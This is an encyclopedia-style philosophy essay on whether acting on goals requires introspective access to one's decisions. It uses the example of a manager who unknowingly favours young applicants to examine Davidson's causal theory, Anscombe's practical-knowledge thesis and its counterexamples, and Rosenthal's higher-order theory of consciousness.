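# Whether an agent must have introspective access to its decisions to be said to act on goals

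## What it means to act on a goal and to have access to a decision

In the philosophy of action, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers disagree about how much a being must know about its own mind to have that capacity. Some tie action closely to self-knowledge, while others accept as agents people who are wrong about why they act and animals that could never say why. The dispute now extends to companies and AI systems, which can pursue something steadily while their stated reasons are false. Whether someone can deserve blame for a choice when she does not know what determined it is a separate question that is easily confused with this one.

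### A manager who hires the young

A manager sincerely says that she hires for experience, but her choices favour young applicants. Whenever a job advert draws few young people, she rewrites it and says she is trying to attract better applicants.

Psychologists can put a number on a gap like hers. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then say how much each attribute had counted. The weights that the researchers estimate from the choices are the revealed weights. The weights that the chooser states are the reported weights. In the simplest model of such a choice, a person multiplies each option's score on an attribute by the weight of that attribute, adds up the products and takes the option with the higher total. Suppose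 the manager's weights are these:

| Feature | Revealed weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Youth | 0.8 | 0 |
| Low salary | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The manager now has two applicants, each scored from 0 to 1 on every feature. Ruth has 0.9 for experience, 0.2 for youth and 0.3 for low salary. Ben has 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 on the same features. Ruth wins by 0.78 to 0.36 on the reported weights, but Ben wins by 0.81 to 0.28 on the revealed weights. The manager hires Ben and says afterwards that experience decided it.

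The correlation between her two sets of weights is about -0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and -1 is perfect opposition. In three studies by Morris and colleagues, the average participant scored between 0.57 and 0.86, so the manager is unusually wrong about herself. Her figure is rough, because individual correlations are noisy even with nine attributes, and she has three. In a real hiring record the features would also be correlated, because young applicants tend to have less experience and ask for less money. The experimenters avoided this problem by varying the attributes themselves, and the manager's weights are stipulated as part of the example.

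### Why the adverts suggest a goal

Giving heavy weight to youth could be just a habit. Some people put a CV with a recent graduation date on the "yes" pile without thinking about it. The adverts are harder to explain as habit.

In *The Principles of Psychology*, James (1918) compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round it. Romeo, finding a wall between himself and Juliet, climbs it. His end is fixed and he will change his path as often as he must, whereas the filings' path is fixed and accidents decide whether it leads to the magnet. The manager resembles Romeo in this respect. From here on, acting on a goal means behaving as one does because the behaviour serves an outcome one represents or pursues, and changing the means when circumstances change.

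Researchers on animal learning have developed ways to test this contrast. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, a review of work on psychiatric disorders, defines goal-directed action as the combination of knowing what an action brings about and valuing that outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a test for each part. In contingency degradation, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the food starts to arrive whether it presses or not. An animal that was pressing for the sake of the food presses less. In devaluation, the experimenter makes the reward less attractive, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill, and checks whether the animal still works for it.

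The manager does well on something close to the first test, since she rewrites only when young people stay away. The story contains no evidence about the second. If a new contract required her to staff her team with people who had ten years' experience, young recruits would no longer be useful to her. If she still adjusted her adverts to attract graduates, she would seem more likely to be acting from habit. We would still want to check that she no longer valued youth. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a goal-directed action can look like a habit when the devaluation hasn't worked.

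A sceptic could reply that rewriting when few young people apply is itself a routine, and it might be. Much depends on what she does when rewording stops working. If she turns to campus job fairs, the sceptic needs a second routine to explain that, and a third if she changes method again. Her individual picks could well be automatic even if the sequence as a whole is not. *Hierarchical Action Control* cites an experiment in which rats learned sequences of two responses. The rats performed a sequence less once its reward had lost its value or no longer depended on the sequence, but neither change affected the single responses.

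None of this requires much of a mind. James reports that a headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and that if that foot has been amputated, the frog will often use the left. If the frog is acting on a goal, then acting on a goal doesn't require self-knowledge. Anyone who denies that the frog is acting on a goal needs to name a further condition that it fails to meet. That condition could be access to one's own goals, but it could also be a wider range of behavior than the frog shows.

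### The standard causal theory

Philosophers have mostly started from intentional action, which is narrower than goal pursuit. An intentional action is explained by the agent's own reasons or intentions, unlike a reflex or an accident. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that this starting point makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler agents. The frog may act on a goal without acting intentionally.

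The most widely accepted account of intentional action goes back to a 1963 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates it with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called this pair of a desire and a belief a primary reason. Larry may also want cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. That pair would make sense of the trip equally well, but in the example it is not why he went. Davidson explained the difference by arguing that the desire for a haircut caused the trip and the desire for soda did not.

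On this account, the manager's sincerity does not settle which goal she acted on. Her wish for experienced staff corresponds to the cream soda. It would make sense of many of her hires, and she would cite it for all of them, but her wish for young staff is what moves her. Philosophers who reject causal accounts and explain actions by their purposes can reach the same verdict by asking what she would have done in other circumstances. She would have hired Ben if he had even less experience, but not if he were fifty-five.

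Acting intentionally takes more than having a desire and belief cause one's movement, as Davidson saw. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would satisfy them, yet he has done nothing intentionally. The usual formula is therefore that an action is intentional if beliefs, desires or intentions that make sense of it from the agent's point of view cause it *in the right way*. Philosophers don't agree on what the right way is, but one popular proposal is that the mental state must go on guiding the behaviour, so that the agent would adjust if conditions changed. The manager meets this condition because her adverts do adjust, whereas the climber's loosening grip would not have.

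It is less clear whether she has an *intention* to hire the young. The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions, unlike desires, settle a question and coordinate later steps around the answer. The manager never decided to favour the young, but her conduct is still coordinated around doing so.

The causal formula does not require the agent to know which state caused her action. Davidson gave the example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste without being aware of her reasons. He thought it was enough that she would have reasoned from them to the same action had she been aware of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* adds that few philosophers would accept that all of our actions could be like this. The manager is a harder case than the cook because she might be appalled to discover her preference and stop, whereas the cook would readily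 accept hers. If Davidson's condition is about what the agent would do on discovering her reasons, the manager could fail it.

On Davidson's view, a single action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. If someone flips a switch and alerts a burglar, the action may be intentional as "flipping the switch" but unintentional as "alerting the burglar". Everyone would agree that the manager rewrites the advert intentionally, but they disagree about whether "favouring the young" is also intentional. A causal theorist can say it is if the wish for young staff caused and guided it. A follower of Elizabeth Anscombe cannot, because on her view people act intentionally only under descriptions they know apply to what they are doing.

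### Access to the act, the goal and the process

"She doesn't know what she's doing" can mean very different things. The manager knows what she is doing in the ordinary sense, since she knows that she is editing an advert and offering Ben a job. But people do lose track even of their acts. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) gives the example of drivers who are unaware of each press of the brake.

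The manager lacks access to her goal, meaning the reason for her choice. She also lacks access to the process that turned the applicants' features into a choice. She might have added up all three features, or looked only at age. A person can know the goal without knowing the process. A tenant may know that she cared most about quiet, but not whether she weighed quiet against rent or simply took the quietest flat. For this reason, Morris and colleagues asked their participants about weights and method separately, and they found that only 40% used the full weighing-up that earlier researchers had assumed.

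Which kind of access a philosopher demands makes a large difference. Almost everyone has access to most of their acts, but access to the process behind them is patchier. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people's reports of their decision method were more accurate than chance, but they matched the choices less closely than reports of how much weight people gave each factor. Requiring access to the process would therefore disqualify some ordinary choices but not others.

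### Introspection, consciousness and report

Introspective access is a way of knowing one's own mental states that does not rest on observing one's behaviour as an outsider would. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, a person who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected. The other requirements for introspection are contested. Morris and colleagues compare hearing a song in your head with inferring from your humming that a song is there.

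So the ability to report how one decides is not enough to show introspective access. If the manager had a spreadsheet of her last two hundred decisions, she could correctly report that youth counts for 0.8, but she would have learned it from the records, as an auditor would. A true report can also come from memory, as when a person repeats her therapist's diagnosis. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to choose by randomly generated weights and found that the models could report those weights fairly well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that the training also stored a fact about the preferences, which the models then retrieved without monitoring any decision.

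Consciousness is another distinct concept, which the philosopher Ned Block divided into two kinds in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Access consciousness is the availability of a state's content for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. The manager may feel a small lift whenever a young applicant walks in. This feeling is phenomenally conscious, but having it does not give her the knowledge that it affects her decisions. The causal theory does not obviously require feelings, either. Semler points out that a person can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without the belief or desire feeling like anything.

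Access consciousness is closer to what is at issue. On Block's full definition, which Stoljar quotes in *In Praise of Poise*, the content must be ready for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. The manager's preference for youth controls her adverts, but she cannot put it into words or reason from it when she reviews her hiring policy, so it meets at most one of these three conditions. Even a state that met all three would not amount to introspective access. A thirsty animal could use "there is water over there" in everything it does without representing that it *wants* water. David Rosenthal's theory does require the agent to represent its own state, because it counts a state as conscious only if one has a higher-order thought about being in it.

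### Each action, each agent, and blame

The claim that agency requires introspective access may mean that every action requires it. In that case, the manager, who has no access to the goal of hiring the young, does not act on that goal. Or the claim may mean that only a being capable of such access can act on goals, even if it often acts without it. Semler makes this distinction for consciousness and moral agency, between what an agent needs to exercise a capacity and what it needs to have one.

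Requiring access for every action is a stronger demand than requiring that the agent be the kind of being that can have access. The first demand implies the second, since a being that can never have access could then never act, but the second does not imply the first. If the manager acts on the goal of hiring the young without having access to it, the first demand is false. The second could still be true, because she has access to many of her other goals, such as getting lunch. The same holds for other self-deceived humans, so refuting the second demand requires an agent with no capacity for access at all. The candidates are animals, companies and machines.

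Moral responsibility is being open to praise or blame for what one does, and it is distinct from agency. Semler notes that toddlers act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. A driver who forgets to check her mirror may deserve blame although she pursued no goal in forgetting. One could therefore hold that the manager acts on a goal but excuse her, or deny that she favours the young intentionally but still blame her for never looking at her own record.

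With these distinctions in place, "agency requires introspective access" breaks up into several claims, and the manager fares differently under each:

| Requirement | Result for the manager |
|---|---|
| To do something intentionally, one must know that one is doing it | She intentionally rewrites adverts; she does not intentionally favour the young |
| To act on a goal, one must have access to that goal | She does not act on the goal of hiring the young |
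| To act on a goal, one must have access to the process behind the choice | She fails, and so does the tenant who knows that she wanted quiet but not how she chose |
| To act on goals at all, one must be capable of access to some of them | She passes, and may be acting on a goal she cannot see |
| To be blameworthy for a choice, one must have had access to the reason for it | She is excused |
| To be responsible for anything, one must be capable of such access | She passes, and blame remains possible |

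The kind of access required can change which agents qualify. A company with honest auditors might report its own goals accurately, which would be enough if the requirement were accurate reporting. If the requirement were phenomenal consciousness, an audit would not help the company meet it.

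## The argument that intentional action requires knowing what one is doing

The best-known argument that intentional action requires self-knowledge comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She held that people who do something intentionally know that they are doing it, and know this without observing themselves. If a man sawing a plank says he didn't know he was sawing it, we stop thinking that he is doing so intentionally.

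Her thesis covers only intentional action, so the headless frog that wipes acid off its knee is not a counterexample, even if it doesn't know what it is doing.

### The "Why?" question

Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why are you doing that?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. In her main example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a man is moving his arms up and down. Asking why repeatedly yields the answers that he is operating a pump, that he is pumping water, that he is poisoning the people in the house with that water, and that he wants to kill them to bring about world peace. Each answer redescribes the same activity and gives his purpose in doing what was described before.

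Suppose the pump squeaks and is keeping a neighbour awake. If we ask the man why he is keeping her awake, he may say that he didn't know he was. In that case he isn't keeping her awake intentionally, even though he is doing it with the same arm movements that pump the water. This is why philosophers say that an action is intentional only *under a description*. In Davidson's example, a person intentionally flips a switch and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. If the man at the pump had not known about the poison, he would have been poisoning the household unintentionally, though we might still blame him for not checking the water.

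An onlooker often can't tell which description of an action is right. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, gives the example of a man tapping his foot, who could be following some music or sending a coded message to the tenant below. The man himself doesn't need to work out which he is doing, because what he thinks he is doing helps to make it one or the other.

Anscombe called this practical knowledge and, borrowing a phrase from Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands". Ordinary knowledge has to fit the facts, whereas with practical knowledge the facts are supposed to fit the thought. If I set out to write a sentence on a blackboard with my eyes shut and the chalk leaves no mark, the mistake is in my performance, not in my judgement about what to write. Some of her readers, including the philosopher Richard Moran, take "cause" here to mean that the agent's description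 makes the movement the action it is. They think it has little to do with producing the movement.

Practical knowledge resembles introspective access because neither rests on watching oneself as an outsider would. I know what I am writing on the board without looking, though I have to look to know what you are writing. But introspection concerns one's own mental states, whereas Anscombe claimed that we can also know public events, such as the opening of a window, without observation. Philosophers had usually thought that only the mind could be known this way.

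### Reasons to accept the thesis

The example of the man who didn't realise he was sawing supports the thesis less than it first seems to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "I didn't realise" usually expresses complete unawareness. Someone who hesitantly believed he was sawing would not say it, so the example suggests only that we can't be completely unaware of what we do intentionally. Also, asking someone why he is sawing a plank tells him that he is sawing one.

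A better argument starts from actions that are still under way. Suppose Ann is walking to the shop. This can be true even if a bus hits her before she gets there. For it to be true, she must be carrying out a plan, not just taking a few steps in the right direction, and she must have enough know-how that her arrival would be no accident. So she represents herself as walking to the shop, and the representation is true because of her plan and skill. A belief that is true, and not by luck, looks a lot like knowledge. Piñeros Glasscock, in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, draws this argument from the philosophers Will Small and Ben Wolfson, but then tries to show that intentional action does not require knowing what one is doing.

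### The carbon copies

For decades most philosophers thought Donald Davidson had refuted Anscombe. He imagined a man who presses hard on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies but doubting he is succeeding. If all ten copies come out, Davidson said, the man is certainly making them intentionally, though he neither knows nor confidently believes that he is making them.

One reply is that the man does know that he is trying, and Davidson agreed. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, quotes an earlier version of the example in which "all he knows is that he is trying". But this reply gives up much of what Anscombe wanted, since she claimed that the agent knows what is happening on the page, not just that he is trying.

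Michael Thompson's reply concedes less. Normally, someone making copies can check the sheets and do the job again if the lower ones are blank. In that case he is in the course of making ten copies the whole time, and he can know this even if his first attempt produces only six. Thompson compares someone who gets only one attempt to a person who buys a lottery ticket. He may end up with ten copies, but too much depends on luck for this to be a central case of intentional action.

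Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, explains why the example works with making copies but wouldn't work with cutting a strawberry in half. Making ten copies in Davidson's sense is like winning a race, because a person is doing it only if they will succeed. Knowing that one is doing it would therefore require knowing the future. Anscombe's defenders can answer that people intentionally run races, and may win as a result, but don't intentionally win them. Alternatively, they can say that anyone who is winning intentionally knows that she will win. Stathopoulos finds neither answer incoherent, although the first implies that we do fewer things intentionally than we suppose.

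Kneer defends the knowledge requirement more boldly, accepting that the copier acts intentionally and arguing that he also *knows* he is making ten copies. An examinee who reliably gives the right answers may know them even if she thinks she is guessing. Similarly, the copier's real chance of success, rather than his confidence, could justify his belief. Kneer supports this with examples of four people who all succeed. Two want ten copies, which he treats as fairly easy, and two want exactly 57 legible copies out of a possible 100.

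| Person | Task | Confident? | Acts intentionally? | Knows, on Kneer's account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Ten copies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Donald | Ten copies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sally | Exactly 57 copies | Yes | No, she is lucky | No |
| Mary | Exactly 57 copies | No | No, she is lucky | No |

Intention and knowledge go together in every row because the real chance of success decides both.

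Kneer also faces a difficulty that he considers worse than Davidson's. A woman halfway across the Channel can't yet know that she is swimming to France, because it isn't settled whether she will arrive. Kneer answers that we can attribute this knowledge to her in retrospect. If I predict sunshine on good grounds and the sun comes out, people will readily say the next day that I knew it would. In the same way, once the swimmer has landed, we can say that she knew what she was doing all along.

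Evidence about how ordinary people judge such cases is mixed. Kneer mentions preliminary results in which people's willingness to credit an agent with knowledge rose with the real chance of success, not with the agent's confidence. Piñeros Glasscock mentions that in his own online studies, people generally said that someone in the copier's position acts intentionally without knowing. He says he doesn't readily share this intuition, and he doesn't rest his case on it.

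### Sisyphus and the dirty water

His own objection adapts an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about feeling cold. Someone who warms up slowly stops feeling cold by steps too small to notice. Just before the change, she may still correctly believe that she feels cold. But she would believe the same thing a moment later, when it was false, so her belief is right partly by luck. Williamson concluded that feeling cold is not "luminous", meaning that one can feel cold without being in a position to know it.

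In Piñeros Glasscock's version, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with river water. The water is clean at noon and slowly becomes filthy by midnight. Sisyphus is a skilled mopper and concentrates all day. He knows at noon that he is cleaning the floors and at midnight that he is making them dirtier.

The argument depends on the principle that if you know something, you couldn't easily have been wrong about it. Someone who points at the only real barn in a field of convincing fakes doesn't know that it is a barn, because he would have called any of the fakes a barn too. So if Sisyphus knows at one moment that he is cleaning, he must still be cleaning at the next, since he can't tell the two moments apart.

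The full series has about 43 million steps of a millisecond each, from noon to midnight. Five moments are enough to see how it works, if we pretend that neighbouring ones are as hard to tell apart as those in the full series. In this shorter series, the water is clean enough at moments 0, 1 and 2 and too dirty at moments 3 and 4.

1. At moment 0, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floor.
2. By Anscombe's thesis, he knows at moment 0 that he is.
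3. By the principle about knowledge, he is still intentionally cleaning at moment 1.
4. By Anscombe's thesis he knows this too, so he is still intentionally cleaning at moment 2.
5. The same reasoning makes him intentionally clean the floor at moment 3, when the water is too dirty to clean anything.

Piñeros Glasscock avoids the contradiction by rejecting Anscombe's thesis. At moment 2, he says, Sisyphus is cleaning the floor intentionally and doesn't know it.

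A contributor to the Blog of the APA (2018) noted that arguments of this kind assume that finding out whether something is so doesn't change whether it is so. Actions could differ from feelings in this respect, since paying attention to what you are doing might well change what you are doing. Piñeros Glasscock addresses this worry by having Sisyphus pay full attention from the start.

A defender might also say that Sisyphus's intention settles what he is doing, so he can't be wrong about it. But his intention doesn't settle how dirty the water is. Anscombe imagined a man who directs a building project from afar, without receiving reports, and knows what is being built because he gave the orders. Piñeros Glasscock supposes that every worker except the electrician is disobedient or incompetent. The director correctly thinks that the wiring is going in, but he is about as lucky as the man who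 pointed at the real barn.

Beddor and Pavese give the most precise reply in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*. They require the agent to know that she is doing the thing, but not that she is doing it *intentionally*. On their view, Sisyphus knows at moment 0 only that he is cleaning. It follows that he is cleaning at moment 1, but not that he is doing so intentionally, so we cannot apply the thesis a second time.

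This reply faces a difficulty with actions that Anscombe thought can only be done intentionally, such as greeting or marrying someone. Doing one of these would guarantee doing it intentionally, so the chain would start again. Beddor and Pavese therefore deny that any action is intentional by nature. They must also say that at moment 2 Sisyphus cleans the floor but not intentionally, though he is mopping exactly as he was before. That seems odd but acceptable, because by then he has little control over whether his mopping cleans anything.

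### The batter

The next objection involves an agent with plenty of control. Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, use the example of the baseball player Albert Pujols. In 2003 he got a hit in 35.9% of his official attempts, compared with 26.3% for the average major-league player. Suppose he means to get a hit, swings superbly and gets one. He seems to have got it intentionally, since years of practice explain why he succeeds more often than other players. But it is doubtful that he knew, as he swung, that he was getting a hit, because someone who fails almost two times in three could very easily have been wrong.

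Shepherd and Carter conclude that knowledge tolerates less nearby failure than intentional action does. They suggest that a way of forming beliefs has to be right about 90% of the time to produce knowledge, whereas a batter can hit the ball intentionally without succeeding that often. Their case of the batter Pujols also differs from that of Sisyphus, who loses control as the clean water drains away, because Pujols can have the same control on two swings and miss on one of them.

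Beddor and Pavese's revision doesn't help, because the batter doesn't know that he is getting a hit under any reading, intentional or not. Kneer's defence also has a problem, because he makes both intentional action and justified belief depend on the real chance of success. If a chance of about 36% is enough for an intentional hit, he seems committed to saying it is enough for knowledge too, which is hard to believe. If it isn't enough, no one in baseball gets hits intentionally.

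One could accept that and say that only Pujols's swing is intentional, but the same problem arises in everyday tasks. Shepherd and Carter describe Beth, who tries to crack eggs without letting any run down the side of the bowl and often fails. When she succeeds, it would be strange to say that she cracked the egg intentionally but did not intentionally keep the side of the bowl clean. John Schwenkler, a sympathetic reader of Anscombe, concedes that her thesis has exceptions but considers them rare, whereas Beth's case suggests that they are common.

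Pavese has defended the idea that the agent needs to know only that she is *likely enough* to succeed. Shepherd and Carter reply with the example of Ticha, a basketball player who underrates herself. She takes a shot she has a 50% chance of making, thinks her chance is about 25%, and scores. She seems to have scored intentionally, even though her belief about her chances was false.

Together, these cases make a good argument against Anscombe's thesis in its full strength. The batter case is a stronger objection than the Sisyphus case because it doesn't depend on a disputed principle about indistinguishable moments. Shepherd and Carter show that, on other accounts of knowledge too, the batter doesn't know that he is getting a hit.

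### Weaker versions

Davidson himself kept a weaker requirement, that the agent must know what he is doing under at least one description under which it is intentional. The copier may not know that he is making ten copies, but he knows that he is writing. The description can be almost uninformative. Davidson thought that someone tying his shoelaces at least knows that he is moving his body in whatever way tying them takes.

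Hunter argues that Anscombe was closer to this view than most people think. Anscombe wrote that people often fail to achieve what they ultimately want, and that only failure under the "more immediate descriptions" of an action has to be rare. If Hunter is right, Anscombe could accept that the copier was unsure about the tenth sheet, as long as he knew that he was writing.

Other philosophers replace knowledge with belief. Kieran Setiya proposed that the agent must believe she is doing certain things as a means to her end, such as pressing hard on the paper to make copies. All the cases above satisfy a requirement of true belief about some description of the act. The copier correctly believes that he is pressing hard, Sisyphus that he is mopping, and Pujols that he is swinging. Sisyphus meets the requirement even though he would soon have been wrong about the floor, because a belief can be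 true by luck.

Habitual actions are a harder case for this view. Sarah Paul describes a driver on "autopilot" who signals left without realising it and would have to look at the dashboard to find out. A defender can reply that the driver knows she is driving home and that signalling is part of driving home. This reply works only if knowing about the whole journey counts as knowing about each part of it under some description. Shepherd and Carter do not yet reject the weaker requirement, but they list habits and very fast skilled reactions among the cases that could still refute it.

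### What the thesis would show about the manager

The manager who says she hires for experience but favours the young can tell us why she is rewriting an advert. She wants better applicants. But if we ask why she is favouring young people, she will say that she isn't. So if Anscombe was right, she does not favour them intentionally.

The counterexamples don't change this result. The copier, Sisyphus and the batter all mean to do the thing in question, and are only unsure whether they are succeeding, whereas it has never occurred to the manager that she is favouring the young. Someone could reject Anscombe's thesis because of the batter and still think that complete unawareness rules out intentional action. To show that the manager favours the young intentionally, one needs an account, such as the causal theory's, of how a wish she is unaware of could make her action intentional.

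Even in its strongest form, Anscombe's thesis doesn't require an agent to know how she came to make a choice. The man at the pump has to know that he is pumping in order to poison the household. He doesn't have to know why he preferred poison to a bomb, or how much weight he gave world peace against the lives of the people inside. Will Small's version is more demanding, since it requires the agent to know what she is doing, why and how. But his "how" is something like "by operating this pump", and his "why" is the further thing she is doing, such as poisoning the inhabitants. The manager can know that she is hiring Ben, by sending him a contract, in order to fill a vacancy, without knowing how much youth counted in her choice. If "why" also covered whatever made her prefer Ben to Ruth, her mistake about that would mean that she had not hired him intentionally, which is implausible.

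The thesis also leaves open whether she acts on the goal of hiring young people. It sounds odd to say that she pursues this goal but not intentionally, yet it is consistent, because she still changes her adverts when young people don't apply, whatever she would say about the adverts.

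## Rosenthal's higher-order theory and unconscious decisions

The American philosopher David Rosenthal thinks that people can act intentionally on decisions they are entirely unaware of. If he is right, the manager who says she hires for experience may be favouring the young intentionally. Rosenthal is best known for a theory of consciousness that gives a central place to thoughts about one's own mind, but he does not think agents need such thoughts. He thinks beliefs, desires and decisions have almost all the same effects whether or not they are conscious.

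### What makes a state conscious

Rosenthal's theory is about what makes a thought, desire or decision conscious. A person is conscious in a different sense when she is awake and responding to her surroundings, and she can be awake yet have desires she doesn't know about. The manager is awake throughout her interviews, but her preference for youth is unconscious.

The theory starts from the transitivity principle, according to which a mental state is conscious only if one is conscious of being in it. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, take this to be common sense. If a man is jealous of his brother but is unaware of it, nobody would call his jealousy conscious.

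The principle looks circular, because it explains being conscious in terms of being conscious *of* something. Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that a person can be conscious of something without being in a conscious state. A word that flashes too briefly for her to notice can still influence what she says next, so she must have registered it even though she did not consciously see it.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, proposes that we are conscious of a mental state by having a higher-order thought that we are in it. He rejects the philosopher David Armstrong's view that we perceive our mental states with a kind of inner sense, objecting that we have no sense that could do this. The higher-order thought is a separate state from the one it is about. The manager's decision to phone Ben is conscious if she also has the thought that she has decided to phone him.

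The thought has to seem direct. If she infers from a note in her diary that she must have decided to phone Ben, that doesn't make her decision conscious. But Rosenthal excludes only inferences that the person is aware of making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes someone who unconsciously notices the spring in his step and the smile on his face, and unconsciously infers that he is cheerful. According to Rosenthal, this makes his cheerfulness conscious. Yet he has found out about it much as an onlooker would. So a state can be conscious in Rosenthal's sense even if the person has no introspective access to it.

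In Rosenthal's theory, the higher-order thought that makes a decision conscious is usually unconscious itself. It is conscious only if the person has a third-order thought about it, which happens when she introspects, in the narrow sense of turning her attention to her own states. Rosenthal avoids an infinite regress by not requiring higher-order thoughts to be conscious. If they had to be, each would need another conscious thought about it, and so on.

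| State | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | To phone Ben | Starts the phone call |
| Higher-order thought | "I have decided to phone Ben" | Makes the decision conscious |
| Third-order thought | "I am thinking that I have decided to phone Ben" | Makes the higher-order thought conscious |

The philosopher Peter Carruthers once proposed that a state is conscious if it is merely *disposed* to cause a higher-order thought, though he has since given up theories of this kind. Davidson's cook absent-mindedly adds spice to a stew but could readily say why. Her intention may already be conscious on Carruthers's old view, whereas on Rosenthal's it becomes conscious only when she actually thinks that she has it.

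According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, the theory addresses what makes a mental state conscious. It does not specify which states start actions or which actions are intentional, so someone could accept the whole theory and still hold that only conscious decisions produce intentional actions. Rosenthal has a separate argument against that view.

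### The argument about volitions

A volition is the mental state, such as a decision or an intention, that starts an action. Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, argues roughly as follows:

1. An action is intentional if a volition to perform that action starts it.
2. A volition tends to cause the action it does because of its content. A decision to open the window leads to opening the window because that is what it is a decision to do.
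3. A volition has its content whether or not it is conscious.
4. So an unconscious volition can start the action it is a volition to perform, and that action is intentional.

Rosenthal also explains why this conclusion seems wrong to many people. We are aware of our actions as intentional only when the volitions behind them are conscious, so we can't find the other cases by introspection. Inferring from this that intentional actions always have conscious volitions is like inferring that the fridge light is always on because it is on whenever we open the door.

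Rosenthal treats deliberate and voluntary actions in the same way. An action is deliberate if it results from prior deliberation and voluntary if it fits the agent's prior desires, and he thinks both the deliberation and the desires can be unconscious. For unconscious deliberation, he relies on work by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, who reported that people made better complex consumer choices when they had not deliberated consciously. The argument about content doesn't depend on that finding, because it requires only that unconscious thinking can settle what someone does, not that such thinking is superior.

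An experiment by the psychologist Larry Jacoby seems to suggest that volitions have to be conscious, but it can't show this because it varied whether participants were conscious of a word, not whether they were conscious of their volitions. Participants saw a word, such as "reason", and then had to complete the stem "rea–" with any other word. They mostly managed this when they had seen the first word consciously. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, they tended to complete the stem with the word they were supposed to avoid. Rosenthal argues that they had been told to avoid a word they had just seen, and as far as they could tell, they hadn't seen one.

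Rosenthal thinks the effects of consciousness are too small and varied to be of much use. He accepts that some kinds of behaviour almost certainly occur only when the relevant volitions are conscious, but he points out that a single cause could produce both the behaviour and the consciousness. For example, people do long sums better when they do them consciously. We learn the rules of arithmetic by putting them into words, so putting them into words helps us to apply them. According to Rosenthal, it also makes our thoughts conscious, because saying "it's seven" is practically interchangeable with saying "I think it's seven", and anyone ready to say the second already has a higher-order thought. If so, the words improve the arithmetic, and the consciousness is a side effect of using them.

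The argument's third premise is fairly secure. Most philosophers accept unconscious beliefs and desires, which have contents, and it would be odd if decisions were different. Rosenthal also reads Benjamin Libet's timing experiments as showing that volitions occur before they become conscious.

The first premise is easier to resist. It leaves out the causal theory's requirement that the mental state cause the action in the right way, so it faces the problem of Davidson's climber. Suppose the climber had decided to let go, and the decision had merely unnerved him into slipping. He wouldn't have let go intentionally. Rosenthal could repair the premise by requiring the volition to guide the movement as well as start it. That repair doesn't require the volition to be conscious. But someone who thinks only conscious volitions make actions intentional would reject the premise for a different reason,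 and the argument gives her no independent reason to accept it.

If Rosenthal's argument works, it removes the objection that the manager can't have an intention she is unaware of, but it doesn't establish that she has one. Her decision to hire Ben makes hiring Ben intentional, but to favour the young intentionally, she would need a volition to favour them. An unconscious liking for young people is not enough, because a liking can sway a decision without being a decision itself. The adverts are the best evidence that she has something closer to an unconscious plan.

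### Armstrong and Shoemaker on managing one's own mind

Armstrong argued in 1968 that our minds can work purposively only if we are aware of them. He thought an animal that solves a problem in its head has to consider several responses and choose the one that best suits its goals, which requires awareness of its own mental states. Otherwise it wouldn't know what to think next. The idea is attractive if thinking is like driving, since a driver has to see where the car is to correct its course.

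Rosenthal thinks such comparisons with perception are misleading. A thought about your favourite food can make you want some, and wanting some can make you think about where to buy it. Thoughts and desires cause one another in ways that reflect their contents, so you don't have to notice the first thought to have the next one. When our thinking is conscious, we notice these connections, but Rosenthal sees no reason to believe that noticing them determines what we think next.

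Schlosser argues in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action* that even when people deliberate consciously, the relevant considerations just occur to them, which supports this reply. If they had to choose each consideration consciously, they would also have to choose their reasons for choosing it, and so on, and would never start deliberating.

Armstrong's claim is more tempting when desires conflict. Suppose the manager wants to interview one more applicant this afternoon but also wants to leave at four. It might seem that she has to step back and compare her two desires. Rosenthal replies that the desires can interact without her thinking about them. Her desire to leave draws support from her belief that the nursery closes at half past four and her wish to avoid a late fee. Her desire to do the interview has less behind it, because the applicant could come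 on Monday. The better-supported desire wins, and she leaves. She may have thought about the nursery and the applicant, but she need not have had a single thought about what she *wants*. (Whether she wants that desire to be the one that moves her, as in Harry Frankfurt's account of second-order desires, is another question.)

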